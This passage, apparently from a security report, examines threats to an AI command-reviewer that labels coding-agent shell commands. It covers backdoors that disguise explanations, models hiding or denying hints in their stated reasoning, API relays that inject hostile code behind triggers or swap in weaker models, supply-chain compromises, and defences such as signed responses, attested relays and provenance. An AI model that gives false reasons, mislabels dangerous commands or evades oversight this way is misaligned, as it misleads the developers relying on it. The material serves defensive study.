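The same technique weakened a defence called SentiNet, which uses explanations to find triggers in images. In a test with ordinary backdoors, a program using SentiNet's measurements distinguished triggered images from clean ones with at least 97% accuracy. When the backdoor also disguised the explanation, accuracy was at most 66.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

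Comparing several explanation methods may help. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and Noppel and colleagues found that their attacks did not reliably transfer between methods. They expected that an attacker could train a model to fool several methods at once, but did not test this. Later papers propose other defences, including *SHLIME* (2025) against attacks on LIME and SHAP, and *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) against backdoors that alter explanations.

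### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers call a language model's written reasons faithful if they reflect how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, something in the prompt affects the answer directly, though the written reasoning may still look plausible.

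A common test is to add a hint to a question, such as text suggesting a particular answer. If the model changes its answer to match the hint but doesn't mention it, its stated reasons have left out something that affected the answer. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that language models frequently do this. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions cases in which models used a hint and explicitly denied there was one.

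A backdoor's trigger resembles such a hint because it changes the answer without being a good reason for it. The models in these tests did not mention the hints, although nobody had trained them to hide anything. An attacker could train a guard classifier to give a particular false reason whenever the trigger is present.

Some results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others, but it used only one type of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites Emmons and colleagues (2025), who noted that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. This may not help much with a command reviewer, because a capable model can probably label many commands without any written reasoning. The same paper cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models can keep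 writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

A larger model is not a dependable solution. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises earlier tests as showing that larger models are generally more faithful, but *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports evidence that the problem is worse in larger models.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an objection to the hint tests from Zaman and Srivastava (2026), who argue that a model may omit a hint because its written reasoning is incomplete, without being unfaithful. This distinction matters to researchers measuring faithfulness, but it makes little difference to a developer reading a one-sentence explanation, because the trigger is missing either way.

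*Position* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers change the factor that the model gave as its reason and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose the command reviewer labels the download "low risk" and gives the reason "the website belongs to the project". A developer could replace the address with an unrelated one. If the label stayed the same, the stated reason would be doubtful.

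But this test could also mislead the developer. If the original address contained the trigger, replacing the address would remove the trigger too. The label would then change to "high risk", which would seem to confirm the false reason.

### How people respond to misleading explanations

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, a study by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), 589 people in the United States each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating each headline, they saw an AI system's verdict and could change their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. According to the study's 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, 289 participants saw only the verdicts and 300 also saw explanations written by GPT-3.

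The wrong verdicts misled people even without explanations, and false explanations misled them more. The table shows the estimates from the researchers' statistical model of the ratings.

| | Effect of a wrong verdict alone | Further effect of a false explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| Belief in true headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |

False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible. Another possibility is that many people had already rated the headlines correctly, so an honest explanation gave them little reason to change their rating.

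A higher score on a test of careful thinking did not significantly protect participants. Those who thought they knew a headline's topic well were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a false explanation. Participants were less likely to believe false headlines when the explanation did not logically support the verdict. They could notice a bad argument without checking any facts, just as a developer could notice "low risk" next to a description of something dangerous.

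Participants judging news headlines had little to check the AI system's claims against, whereas a developer can usually see the shell command. On the other hand, GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, which can probably write more convincing explanations.

Other studies also found that people often follow wrong advice:

- *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which an AI system disagreed with a person's first choice. When the AI was wrong and gave a text explanation, people without AI experience switched to its answer 73.3% of the time. People with experience switched 36.9% of the time.
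- *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online, using decisions about tutoring. When participants saw only a wrong AI label, the average rate of over-reliance was 66% for tutors and 75.5% for the others. When they saw only a text explanation, the difference between the groups was not significant, so the tutors' expertise may have helped less.

Explanations can improve decisions on average without helping people recognise wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI system that was right in 75% of cases. One group saw only the system's overall advice, while another also saw separate advice for each type of data, with explanations.

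| | Overall advice only | With separate advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Responded appropriately overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The overall result improved because most of the advice was correct. The fall in the second row may be due to chance, because the study did not detect a reliable change in how often people overrode wrong advice, but there was also no sign that the additional information helped them tell good advice from bad. The compromised reviewer's advice would always be wrong for an attacker's commands, so the average improvement would not protect the developer.

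### Explanations that point to facts

Explanations can still be useful. Danry and colleagues cite earlier research in which honest explanations helped people judge information and reduced their overreliance on AI systems.

An explanation is most useful when it gives facts the developer can verify independently. A developer can easily compare "Deletes the folder called build" with the command. "Safe because the website is reputable" gives only the tool's assessment of the website. A better explanation would show the full address and list the files the command will change.

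These facts should come from a part of the system the attacker has not compromised. If the reviewing model writes the list of files, a backdoor can make the model leave one out. The host program is a better source, but only if it shows the command that will actually run, because a hostile hook can replace the command after the review.

Claude Code applies a similar principle to lasting permissions. Anthropic says Claude Code offers to stop asking about an action only when the prompt can show the user everything this choice would allow.

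Even the exact command may not tell a developer what it will do. "npm test" runs whatever test script the project has defined, so the developer has to read that script as well. In the running example, the command shows where the script comes from but not what it contains. The developer would need to download the script and read it before running it, or run it somewhere it can do no damage.

People also have to look at the facts they are given. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command displayed in front of them. Delaying the AI system's answer can encourage checking. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on food choices in which people had limited access to the AI's recommendations and had to think for themselves. This reduced overreliance on the AI, but people found the task more tiring. The command reviewer could hide its label until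 the developer has made a first judgement. Most people wouldn't tolerate this for every command, but they might accept it for the few that delete data or run code from an unknown source.

According to OpenAI, Codex keeps transcripts of Auto-review sessions by default, so a developer can also compare the reviewer's reasons with the requests it approved later. This comparison comes too late to stop a harmful command, but it could reveal a pattern that is hard to see in a single prompt.

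## Model providers, API relays and client libraries

If the command reviewer uses a provider's model instead of a downloaded guard classifier, the developer has no weights to inspect. The command and the verdict also pass through several programs on the way to the provider and back, and whoever controls any of them can change the verdict.

### The path of a safety query

In the running example, the hook writes a request containing the download command, instructions for judging it and the allowed labels. It passes this text to a client library, a package that formats requests for the provider's API. The library adds the developer's API key and sends the request over an encrypted connection, either directly to the provider or to a relay, a service that forwards requests to one or more providers. The provider's servers check the key, run the model and return the answer. The client library extracts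 the label and explanation, and the hook passes them to the host program.

| Point on the path | Who could change the verdict | How |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine | Malware | Changes the command before it leaves, or the label after it arrives |
| Client library | Someone who publishes a malicious version | Does the same from inside the command reviewer's own process |
| Relay | Its operator, or an intruder | Adds instructions, chooses another model or rewrites the answer |
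| Provider's systems | An intruder | Alters the model, its instructions or its answers |
| Provider | The company or an authorised employee | Replaces or retrains the model |

Altering the request sent to a model can do as much harm as altering its response. If someone on the path between the client and the provider replaces an unfamiliar web address with a well-known one, an uncompromised model may return "low risk". The provider's records would then show a reasonable response to the request it received.

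### Attacks before the query leaves the machine

Malware on a user's machine can read and change a query before the sending program encrypts it. McCarty's *Sneaky NPM packages targeting Claude Code* describes an npm package that intercepted traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic. McCarty's company, Safety, identified the package in October 2025, about two months after its first release. The package contained the genuine Claude Code and three extra files. When a user started the program, the malware looked for login data and loaded one of its files into the real Claude Code. That file copied the user's prompts and conversations to the attacker's server.

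The malware also contacted the server every 60 seconds for instructions, one of which could redirect the user's requests to a different Claude model. A safety check that sent its queries through the same process could therefore have received answers from a weaker model than the user had chosen. McCarty found this feature in the code but does not report that the attacker used it.

In May 2026, attackers also published malicious versions of Mistral's official client library. Mistral (2026) traces them to the compromise of TanStack, a widely used open-source library, and to a worm (malware that spreads by itself) in the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign. The npm versions did not work because one of their files pointed to a missing file. According to GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026), the one on PyPI ran hostile code when a program imported it on Linux, and the attackers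 had bypassed the project's normal release pipeline. The PyPI version stayed up for two to four hours on 12 May.

LiteLLM advises affected users to look for a downloaded file named after the Transformers library. The guardrails-ai malware also used this name as a disguise, and the attackers uploaded the two packages within roughly an hour of each other. Both facts support the link between the two attacks.

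Mistral says its investigation found an affected developer device but no impact on its global infrastructure. If so, the attack did not change its models' answers. But a command reviewer that imported the malicious version of Mistral's client library would have run hostile code in the same process that received the model's verdicts. GitLab calls the code a dropper, a program that fetches other malware, and does not mention changed answers. This compromise did not affect LiteLLM because it calls Mistral's API directly instead of using the client library.

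### Why encryption does not stop a relay

Connections to model APIs use TLS, a protocol that encrypts data between two endpoints and lets the client check that it has reached the server it asked for. When a developer enters a relay's address, that server is the relay. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) explains that the relay decrypts the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. Both connections work as intended, but the relay holds the whole conversation in readable form between them. An attacker on the developer's Wi-Fi network would have to break the encryption or forge a certificate to read the conversation, while the relay's operator can read it without doing either.

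People use relays for ordinary reasons, such as lower prices, one key for many models, or access from a region the provider does not serve. Switching to a relay requires only changing the API address. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, looked at 25 popular applications that could sensibly let users change this address and found that 23 did. They argue that users let a relay read their traffic so that it can forward it, but never agree to let it change the content. The agent cannot enforce that limit.

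Relays can also forward requests to other relays. The developer chooses only the first one, and any of the others can change the answer.

A relay is especially dangerous to a safety tool when the agent and the command reviewer share it, because the relay can replace the agent's command with a hostile one and then return "low risk" when the reviewer submits that command for assessment. If the reviewer contacts the provider directly, the relay can't alter the assessment. The host program calls the hook after the command has arrived, so the reviewer checks the hostile command and may flag it as dangerous, even though it can't detect the substitution.

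Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, used an experimental relay to test how four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) respond to altered answers. Without additional protection, none of the agents resisted any of the attacks. A list of permitted commands and a review by a language model both helped, but neither stopped every attack.

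Tests of the finished code may not reveal the tampering either. Luo and colleagues had a relay alter the agent's fixes for bugs in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Across 60 runs, a hidden security check failed 69% of the time, compared with 10.5% without tampering, while the project's ordinary tests passed in 51.7% of runs. Many of the altered fixes must have looked successful, but the paper's introduction overstates the result. It says that the check failed in 69% of cases "with public tests still passing", which is impossible if the tests passed in only 51.7% of runs.

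### Malicious relays in the wild

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) measured what real relays do. They bought access to 28 relays from the marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post summarising the paper, they ran a coding agent through each relay in a sandbox, carried out every command the relay returned and recorded what happened. They also let the relays see planted login keys for Amazon's cloud service and a planted cryptocurrency wallet key, to detect whether anyone used them.

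| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put hostile code into the agent's commands | 1 | 8 |
| Hid this behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted Amazon key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the relays with a trigger attacked only after the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the agent seemed to be running without human approval on a Rust or Go project. A developer who tried either relay with a few test requests would have found nothing wrong.

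Liu and colleagues counted a relay as injecting code only if it changed a command or dependency into one the attacker controlled. Changing "high risk" to "low risk" would not have met this definition, so the nine cases cannot be used to estimate how often relays falsify labels.

An honest operator can also pass traffic to a relay that someone else controls. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected relays as decoys, and other people's services began to send traffic through them. The decoys carried 440 OpenAI Codex sessions, and in 401 of these the agent could run commands without asking. Whoever controlled the decoys could have changed those commands, and the users had no way of knowing that their traffic went through the decoys.

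### A test of 20 relays

Later in 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested whether relays provide the model they advertise. They selected 20 relays offering OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and ten charged the same or more. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the genuine model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong. They sent each question five times to the relays and the official APIs.

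Seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten differed from the official API for at least one model. If price made no difference, a gap this large would still occur about 7% of the time, so the link with price is uncertain. The smallest difference was 5.6 percentage points. In the largest, one cheap relay answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, while the official model answered all of them correctly.

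A relay's results may differ because it added instructions or changed the settings, so a difference does not prove that it substituted another model. One relay that differed appeared to wrap requests in a coding program's instructions, which could explain its lower score.

Wu and colleagues also sent harmless requests for code and installation instructions and checked the answers for hostile additions, confirming none in 3,332 responses. However, four relays returned tool calls (requests for the client to run a tool) although the original request had disabled them. Wu and colleagues received 30 such calls, 24 of them from one relay, and none when they repeated the test. The calls named a dummy tool, and nobody ran them. Wu and colleagues could not determine whether the relay, the model or a format conversion had caused the calls. A command reviewer that asks only for a label should therefore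 reject any tool call it gets back, rather than rely on the setting to prevent them.

Wu and colleagues found no hostile code, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' findings because the two teams tested different services in different ways. Most of the relays in the earlier study came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Wu and colleagues mainly chose services with an English interface, public prices and payment by card or PayPal. They sent single requests, planted no keys and ran no commands. They might have detected the relay that waited for 50 requests, since they sent more than that to most services. They would probably have missed the one that waited for an unsupervised agent working in Rust or Go.

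Chance could also explain the result. In the earlier study, one in 28 paid relays put hostile code into commands. If the rate were the same among the services Wu and colleagues could have chosen, a random sample of 20 would contain no such relay about 48% of the time.

### What a substituted model does to risk labels

The differences Wu and colleagues found would affect a command reviewer, although neither study measured risk labels. A weaker model may miss a danger that the official model recognises, for example in an unusually written command. Suppose the official model labels 2% of dangerous commands "low risk" and the substitute labels 20% that way. A relay that sends a quarter of its requests to the substitute would raise the overall rate to 6.5%. The same command might also get different labels on different days.

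Occasional substitution is hard to detect if the models are similar. Wu and colleagues simulated it by mixing real answers from Astra with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. Their test detected the substitution in only 4% of simulations when a quarter of the answers came from Luna, and in 77.7% when half did.

The relay may also return no label, for example because its model refuses the request. In the second round of tests, one relay's version of Opus refused 29 of 135 harmless questions, whereas the official model refused one. A command without a label runs unchecked if the command reviewer fails open, and is blocked if it fails closed.

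Instructions added by a relay could shift the labels even if the model is genuine. For example, a hidden instruction to be helpful to programmers might make the model more lenient towards risky commands without anyone intending it. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the pieces of text by which providers count and bill) than the official API did for the same requests. For one short question, the official API counted 36 tokens and two relays counted 4,416. The extra tokens could come from a long hidden instruction, or the relays may have reported false numbers.

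A developer who tested the official model and then decided to run every "low risk" command automatically has evidence only about that model. The decision may not be safe with whatever model an API relay provides.

### Intruders at the provider

An intruder at the provider could change the verdicts of every customer, including those who connect directly. The TanStack compromise that affected Mistral also reached OpenAI. According to Sharma's *The OpenAI TanStack incident*, the attacker used TanStack's own release pipeline to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026) reports that the attack affected two OpenAI employees' devices. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it saw unauthorised access and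 attempts to steal credentials in a limited number of its internal code repositories. The attacker did obtain some credentials.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the company found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or changed its software. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to replace the certificates that identify its Mac applications as genuine, and asked users to update those applications by 12 June.

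If OpenAI's statement is right, the models that answer customers' safety queries were not affected. OpenAI has the best view of its own systems, but it has an interest in reassuring its customers, who can't check the statement themselves. Sharma argues that such a statement matters but has limits as evidence.

No intruder in these incidents is publicly known to have falsified a provider's safety verdicts. Mistral and OpenAI report that their central systems were unaffected, and the relays that Liu and colleagues caught had changed commands, not labels. Customers see only the answers, so a case of falsified verdicts would probably become public only if the provider discovered and disclosed it.

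### Signed responses

Checks on the developer's machine can catch some attacks by a malicious relay. In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues tested a filter that allowed downloads only from approved websites and installations only of approved packages. It blocked every attack in their artificial test set and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. Attackers who knew about the filter got past it every time, for example by placing their code on an approved website. This kind of filter also can't detect a falsified label, because the words "low risk" look the same whether the model or the relay wrote them.

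To detect a falsified label, the command reviewer needs to know who produced it. Luo and colleagues propose a system called sign-c, which uses digital signatures. The provider signs with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create one. A small program called a gateway runs in front of the provider's model, and another, called a shim, runs beside the agent. They work as follows:

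1. The shim obtains the provider's public key and a rule that every answer must carry a signature. These come directly from the provider or with the shim's installation files, so the relay can't alter them.
2. The shim signs the request with its own key and sends it through the relay. The gateway checks this signature before passing the request to the model.
3. The gateway takes from the model's answer the parts that determine what the agent does next, namely the tool calls with their names and inputs, and the reason the model stopped. It puts them in a standard form so that harmless changes to spacing or order do not matter.
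4. The gateway signs a short record and sends it with the answer.
5. The shim calculates the same record from the answer it received, and rejects the answer if the records differ or the signature is missing or invalid.

The record is

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩

Here *s* identifies the session and *t* the turn within it, *q* is the request, *c* is the part of the answer that determines the agent's action, κ puts each into standard form, and *H* is a cryptographic hash function. If the relay changes a tool call, the hash changes, and the relay lacks the key to sign a new record. If it reuses an old answer, the session or turn will not match. The relay can still stop forwarding messages, but the developer would notice.

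Luo and colleagues tested the system with new-api, a popular open-source program for running relays. The system rejected every altered answer and no unaltered ones, and added only 0.0167% to the response time. But they ran the gateway themselves, and the system protects users only if providers adopt it. According to the blog post, the full paper by Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls.

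The system signs tool calls but not ordinary text, so it would also need a change before it could protect many safety tools. If the command reviewer's model writes "low risk" as text, a relay can change the words and the signature will still be valid. The command reviewer could instead ask the model to return its verdict as a tool call, with the label and explanation as inputs, so that the signature covers both.

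The signed record also omits the model's name. Luo and colleagues expect the shim to detect a different model because its key would not match, but that works only if the models have different keys. Liu and colleagues propose a signed response that includes the model's name, which would be safer if a provider used one key for all its models.

### Attested relays

Xie and colleagues take another approach that doesn't require the provider to do anything. Their relay, AEGIS, handles messages inside an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator cannot read or change what happens there. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running in the enclave. A developer uses the relay as follows:

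1. The operator publishes the source code of the program that will handle the messages, and records the release in a public log.
2. The developer, or a coding agent acting for them, reviews the code, builds the program from it and saves its measurement, a hash of the finished program.
3. At the start of each session, a small program on the developer's machine sends the enclave a new random number. The enclave returns an attestation containing the measurement of the running program, the random number and a hash of the certificate for its encrypted connection.
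4. The developer's program compares these with the expected values and checks the hardware maker's signature. It sends the request only if everything matches.
5. The program in the enclave forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a fixed list and returns the answer unchanged.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old attestation. The certificate hash proves that the encrypted connection ends inside this enclave, so the operator can't decrypt the messages before they reach it. The operator can still see the messages' length and timing, and can count tokens for billing.

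AEGIS protects the whole answer, including a label in ordinary text, and adds about six milliseconds to each request. Its weak point is the review in the second step, because an attestation identifies the program without showing that it is harmless. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted program to 851 lines to make the review manageable. In a small trial, they planted ten faults and asked two coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten. A relay that converts requests between providers' formats could not use this design as it stands, because the program forwards everything unchanged.

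| | Signed responses | Attested relay |
|---|---|---|
| Relay changes a label | Detected if the signature covers the label | Prevented |
| Relay copies passwords from the traffic | Prevented only with additional encryption | Prevented |
| Malware changes the label after the check | Not detected | Not detected |
| Provider's model gives a false label | Not detected | Not detected |
| Who has to adopt it | Provider and user | Relay operator and user |

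The fourth row follows from what the two systems check. If a backdoor in the provider's model makes it label a dangerous command "low risk", the gateway still signs the answer because it came from the provider's model, and the attested relay delivers it unchanged. Luo and colleagues explicitly exclude the case of a provider that controls the model's weights, and Xie and colleagues assume that the provider and model are honest.

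Running the model itself in an enclave would not solve this problem either. Like pinning, attestation could show that the weights had not changed, but they might have contained the backdoor from the start.

### When the model changes without notice

Changed labels alone do not show whether anyone attacked the tool, because the provider may have quietly switched to a cheaper model, as in the earlier example. A relay may also have made the switch. A signature that covers the label, or an attested relay, could rule out a change in transit, but neither can distinguish a routine update at the provider from a hostile one.

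A relay's behaviour under the same model name can change within weeks. Wu and colleagues repeated their comparison after 11 to 18 days for 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine differed from the official API in both rounds, five only in the first, and two only in the second. One relay that charged the official price answered the Astra questions slightly better than the official API in the first round, but almost 25 percentage points worse in the second. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered the same question correctly. This is consistent with the relay sending part of its traffic to an older model, but Wu and colleagues could not confirm it.

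Small changes in a relay's score are harder to interpret because the official Astra API scored between 95.2% and 99.2% on different days. A relay whose score drops by three points may not have changed at all. The model name in the response is not conclusive either, because the relay can return any name. One relay gave two different names for Astra within the same set of requests.

A developer can at least find out where the change happened by sending a set of commands with known labels several times on the same day, both through the relay and directly to the provider. If only the relay's labels have changed, the cause is the relay or something behind it. If both sets of labels have changed in the same way, the likely cause is the provider's model or the client library that both routes share. However, a relay that recognises the test commands can hide the change by passing them to the genuine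 model.

A sudden change in many labels probably has an ordinary cause, because a careful attacker would avoid such a conspicuous change. Whatever the cause, until the developer has retested the tool, it is safer for a person to approve the commands it would otherwise run automatically. A provider could remove much of this uncertainty by announcing changes in advance and including a signed record of the exact model version with each answer. But an intruder who altered the model without changing its version name would still go unnoticed.

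## What signatures and provenance records prove

A signed API response can show which provider sent an answer, but not whether the answer is right. Signatures on packages and checkpoints have the same limit. Signatures can still stop real attacks, provided the developer knows what each check shows.

### Four claims about a component

Suppose the command reviewer's maintainers release a new version of its hook package. The developer might want to know four things about the file:

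| Claim | What can support it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It is the publisher's file, byte for byte | Pinning to a hash | The publisher's file was already hostile |
| This party published it | A signature | A thief used the party's key or account |
| This process built it from this source | A provenance attestation | Someone interfered with the process or the source |
| It behaves well | Testing and review | The tests missed the harmful behaviour |

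How well pinning protects a developer depends on where the hash came from. If the developer copies it from the page that offers the file, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too. Recording the hash while testing the package avoids this problem.

A pinned hash matches only one version. A signature lets the developer recognise later versions from the same publisher, but those versions may behave differently from the one the developer tested.

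### How a package gets an attestation

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how software was built and for grading the security of the build. Sigstore is a system for signing software without long-lived keys. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, describes how registries combine such records with trusted publishing, which lets a registered workflow publish a package without a maintainer's password or token. For an npm package built on GitHub, the process works roughly like this:

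1. The maintainers tell npm which repository and workflow may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a short-lived token that identifies it.
3. The workflow builds the package and writes a record with the package's hash, the repository and the build service. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record can also list the build instructions and the hashes of dependencies.
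4. Sigstore checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary signing key to the workflow.
5. The workflow signs the record with this key, and a public log stores an entry about the signature.
6. npm checks that the workflow is the registered one and publishes the package with its attestation.

To check the attestation, a program on the developer's side calculates the hash of the downloaded package and compares it with the recorded hash. It then verifies the signature and compares the recorded repository and workflow with the ones the developer expects. Attackers can get a valid attestation for a package built from their own repository, so a program that skips the last comparison would accept that package.

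The comparison can also be too strict. Certificates name the branch or version tag as well as the repository, and the branch or tag often changes between releases. Santos-Grueiro found that comparing the full name would have raised an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two such signed releases. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced this to 13.9%. Developers who get an alert at almost every update would probably stop reading them.

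Many packages have no attestation to check. Santos-Grueiro sampled packages that publish regularly and found signed provenance for 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. About 40% of the sampled PyPI packages had an attestation on at least one release. The shares for whole registries are probably lower, because the samples left out packages that rarely publish.

### How a checkpoint gets a signature

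The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a specification for signing models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes its format as a signature over the hashes of the files in a model's folder. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program calculates a hash for each file and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher signs the list, using either its own key or a short-lived Sigstore certificate.
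3. The publisher distributes the signature with the model. A Sigstore signature comes in a bundle that, as *Sentry* (2025) explains, includes the certificates or public key needed to check it.
4. The user's computer calculates the hashes again, compares them with the list and checks that the signature belongs to the expected publisher.

A signature protects only the files that were signed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and that people frequently change or add templates afterwards. An attacker could alter a guard classifier's chat template without invalidating a signature on the weights. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs closes this gap.

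NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue with the OpenSSF format, but users have to set up signature verification themselves when they download one. There seems to be no count of signed models on Hugging Face comparable to the figures for packages.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing on an ordinary processor is too slow for frequent checks of models that can exceed a terabyte. Slow hashing is less of a problem for a small guard classifier, but a model of any size needs a new signature after every change, such as further training.

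Models are often quantized, which means their weights are stored with less precision to save memory. The original publisher usually doesn't make the quantized copy, so the publisher's signature does not cover it. Whoever converts the model can sign the copy, but this proves only who made it, not that the conversion is faithful.

Someone could check the conversion by repeating it and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly, partly because the format has no field for the software environment. When Liu and Tsai supplied the missing settings for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files byte for byte on one common type of processor, so better records would make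 many conversions checkable.

Liu and Tsai also tried to detect tampering statistically, without an exact copy, but their test missed a targeted edit. An exact copy proves that nobody tampered with the conversion, but the original weights could still contain a backdoor.

Unlike a package attestation, a model signature does not record how the publisher made the model. Such a record would have to cover the training data and training process, and it still would not show that the data were free of poisoned examples.

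### "It is signed and attested, therefore it is safe"

This argument needs several premises:

1. The attestation is valid and names the project's own repository and workflow.
2. The package therefore contains only what the workflow made from the project's source code.
3. The maintainers meant no harm and nobody else slipped hostile code into the source.
4. Code written with good intentions behaves well.

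An attestation can establish the first premise. The TanStack compromise of May 2026 showed that the second can still be false.

OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) reproduces GitHub's advisory on the attack (CVE-2026-45321). The attacker published all 84 malicious versions on npm through TanStack's trusted publisher between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May. They did not change the release workflow and had no permission to edit the project's repository.

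In the attack described in SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the attacker proposed a code change from their own copy of TanStack's repository, and one of TanStack's workflows ran the proposed code with the main repository's privileges. This code altered a cache, a store of files that several workflows reuse to save time. When the release workflow later loaded the cache, the attacker's code ran in that workflow, copied the short-lived publishing token from memory and published the packages.

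The attestations were valid and correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the build service. But the malware came in through the cache and the attacker's copy of the repository, so a careful developer reviewing TanStack's source code would not have found it.

Kurmi (2026), of StepSecurity, whose software detected the attack, wrote that the packages carried valid attestations at SLSA Build Level 3. SLSA disputes this, saying that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to stop builds from poisoning each other's caches or reaching the signing secrets. SLSA is defending its own standard, but the advisory supports its point, since the attacker needed both a poisoned cache and a stolen token.

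Level 3 would have blocked this route, but it does not establish the third premise, because a hostile maintainer can put harmful code in the source, and even a perfectly isolated service will build it and record the build correctly.

The fourth premise is especially weak for guard classifiers, because an honest team could sign every file and publish an accurate training record without knowing that an attacker had poisoned the data.

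### Which attacks attestations can stop

Attestations remain useful because many attackers steal a publishing credential without gaining control of the build. Their releases lack the usual attestation, so an installer can refuse them.

The package manager pnpm offers a rule of this kind, which rejects a release if it has weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro tested it on reconstructions of 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and involved 41 malicious releases. The rule flagged 17 releases from five attacks, including both malicious versions of axios. It missed LiteLLM's March releases because the project had not published attestations before.

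The attackers could have avoided detection in 15 of the 17 cases by adding evidence. In most of these, an attestation from their own repository would have been enough, because pnpm checks whether evidence exists but not which repository it names. Comparing the repository as well would make detection harder to avoid.

The rule also blocks legitimate releases. It blocked installation of 16 of 1,000 popular packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. A single release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. It was a security fix for an older version, which a maintainer had published by hand without an attestation.

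The table applies the checks to cases from earlier sections. Most answers are conditional because a check helps only if the publisher supports it and the user's software enforces it.

| Case | Relevant check | Would it have stopped the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed version tags of trivy-action | Pinning | Yes, for pipelines pinned to the hash of a clean version |
| LiteLLM, March | Attestation | Only if the project had already used attestations and installers had required them |
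| Mistral's PyPI library | Attestation | Probably, if installers had required one from the normal release pipeline |
| guardrails-ai | Attestation | Unclear, because the attacker could also start the project's workflows |
| LiteLLM, October | Attestation | Only if it named the lookalike repository and the installer compared the exact name |
| TanStack | Attestation | No |
| Fake Privacy Filter | Model signature | Only if OpenAI had signed the real model and users had checked for its signature |
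| Guard classifier with its publisher's own backdoor | Model signature | No |

An attestation that fails to stop an attack can still speed up the investigation by showing where to look. TanStack's attestations pointed to the release workflow. SLSA notes that both runs of this workflow failed, although packages appeared while they were running. An automatic alert for packages that appear during a failed run could have shortened the attack by hours.

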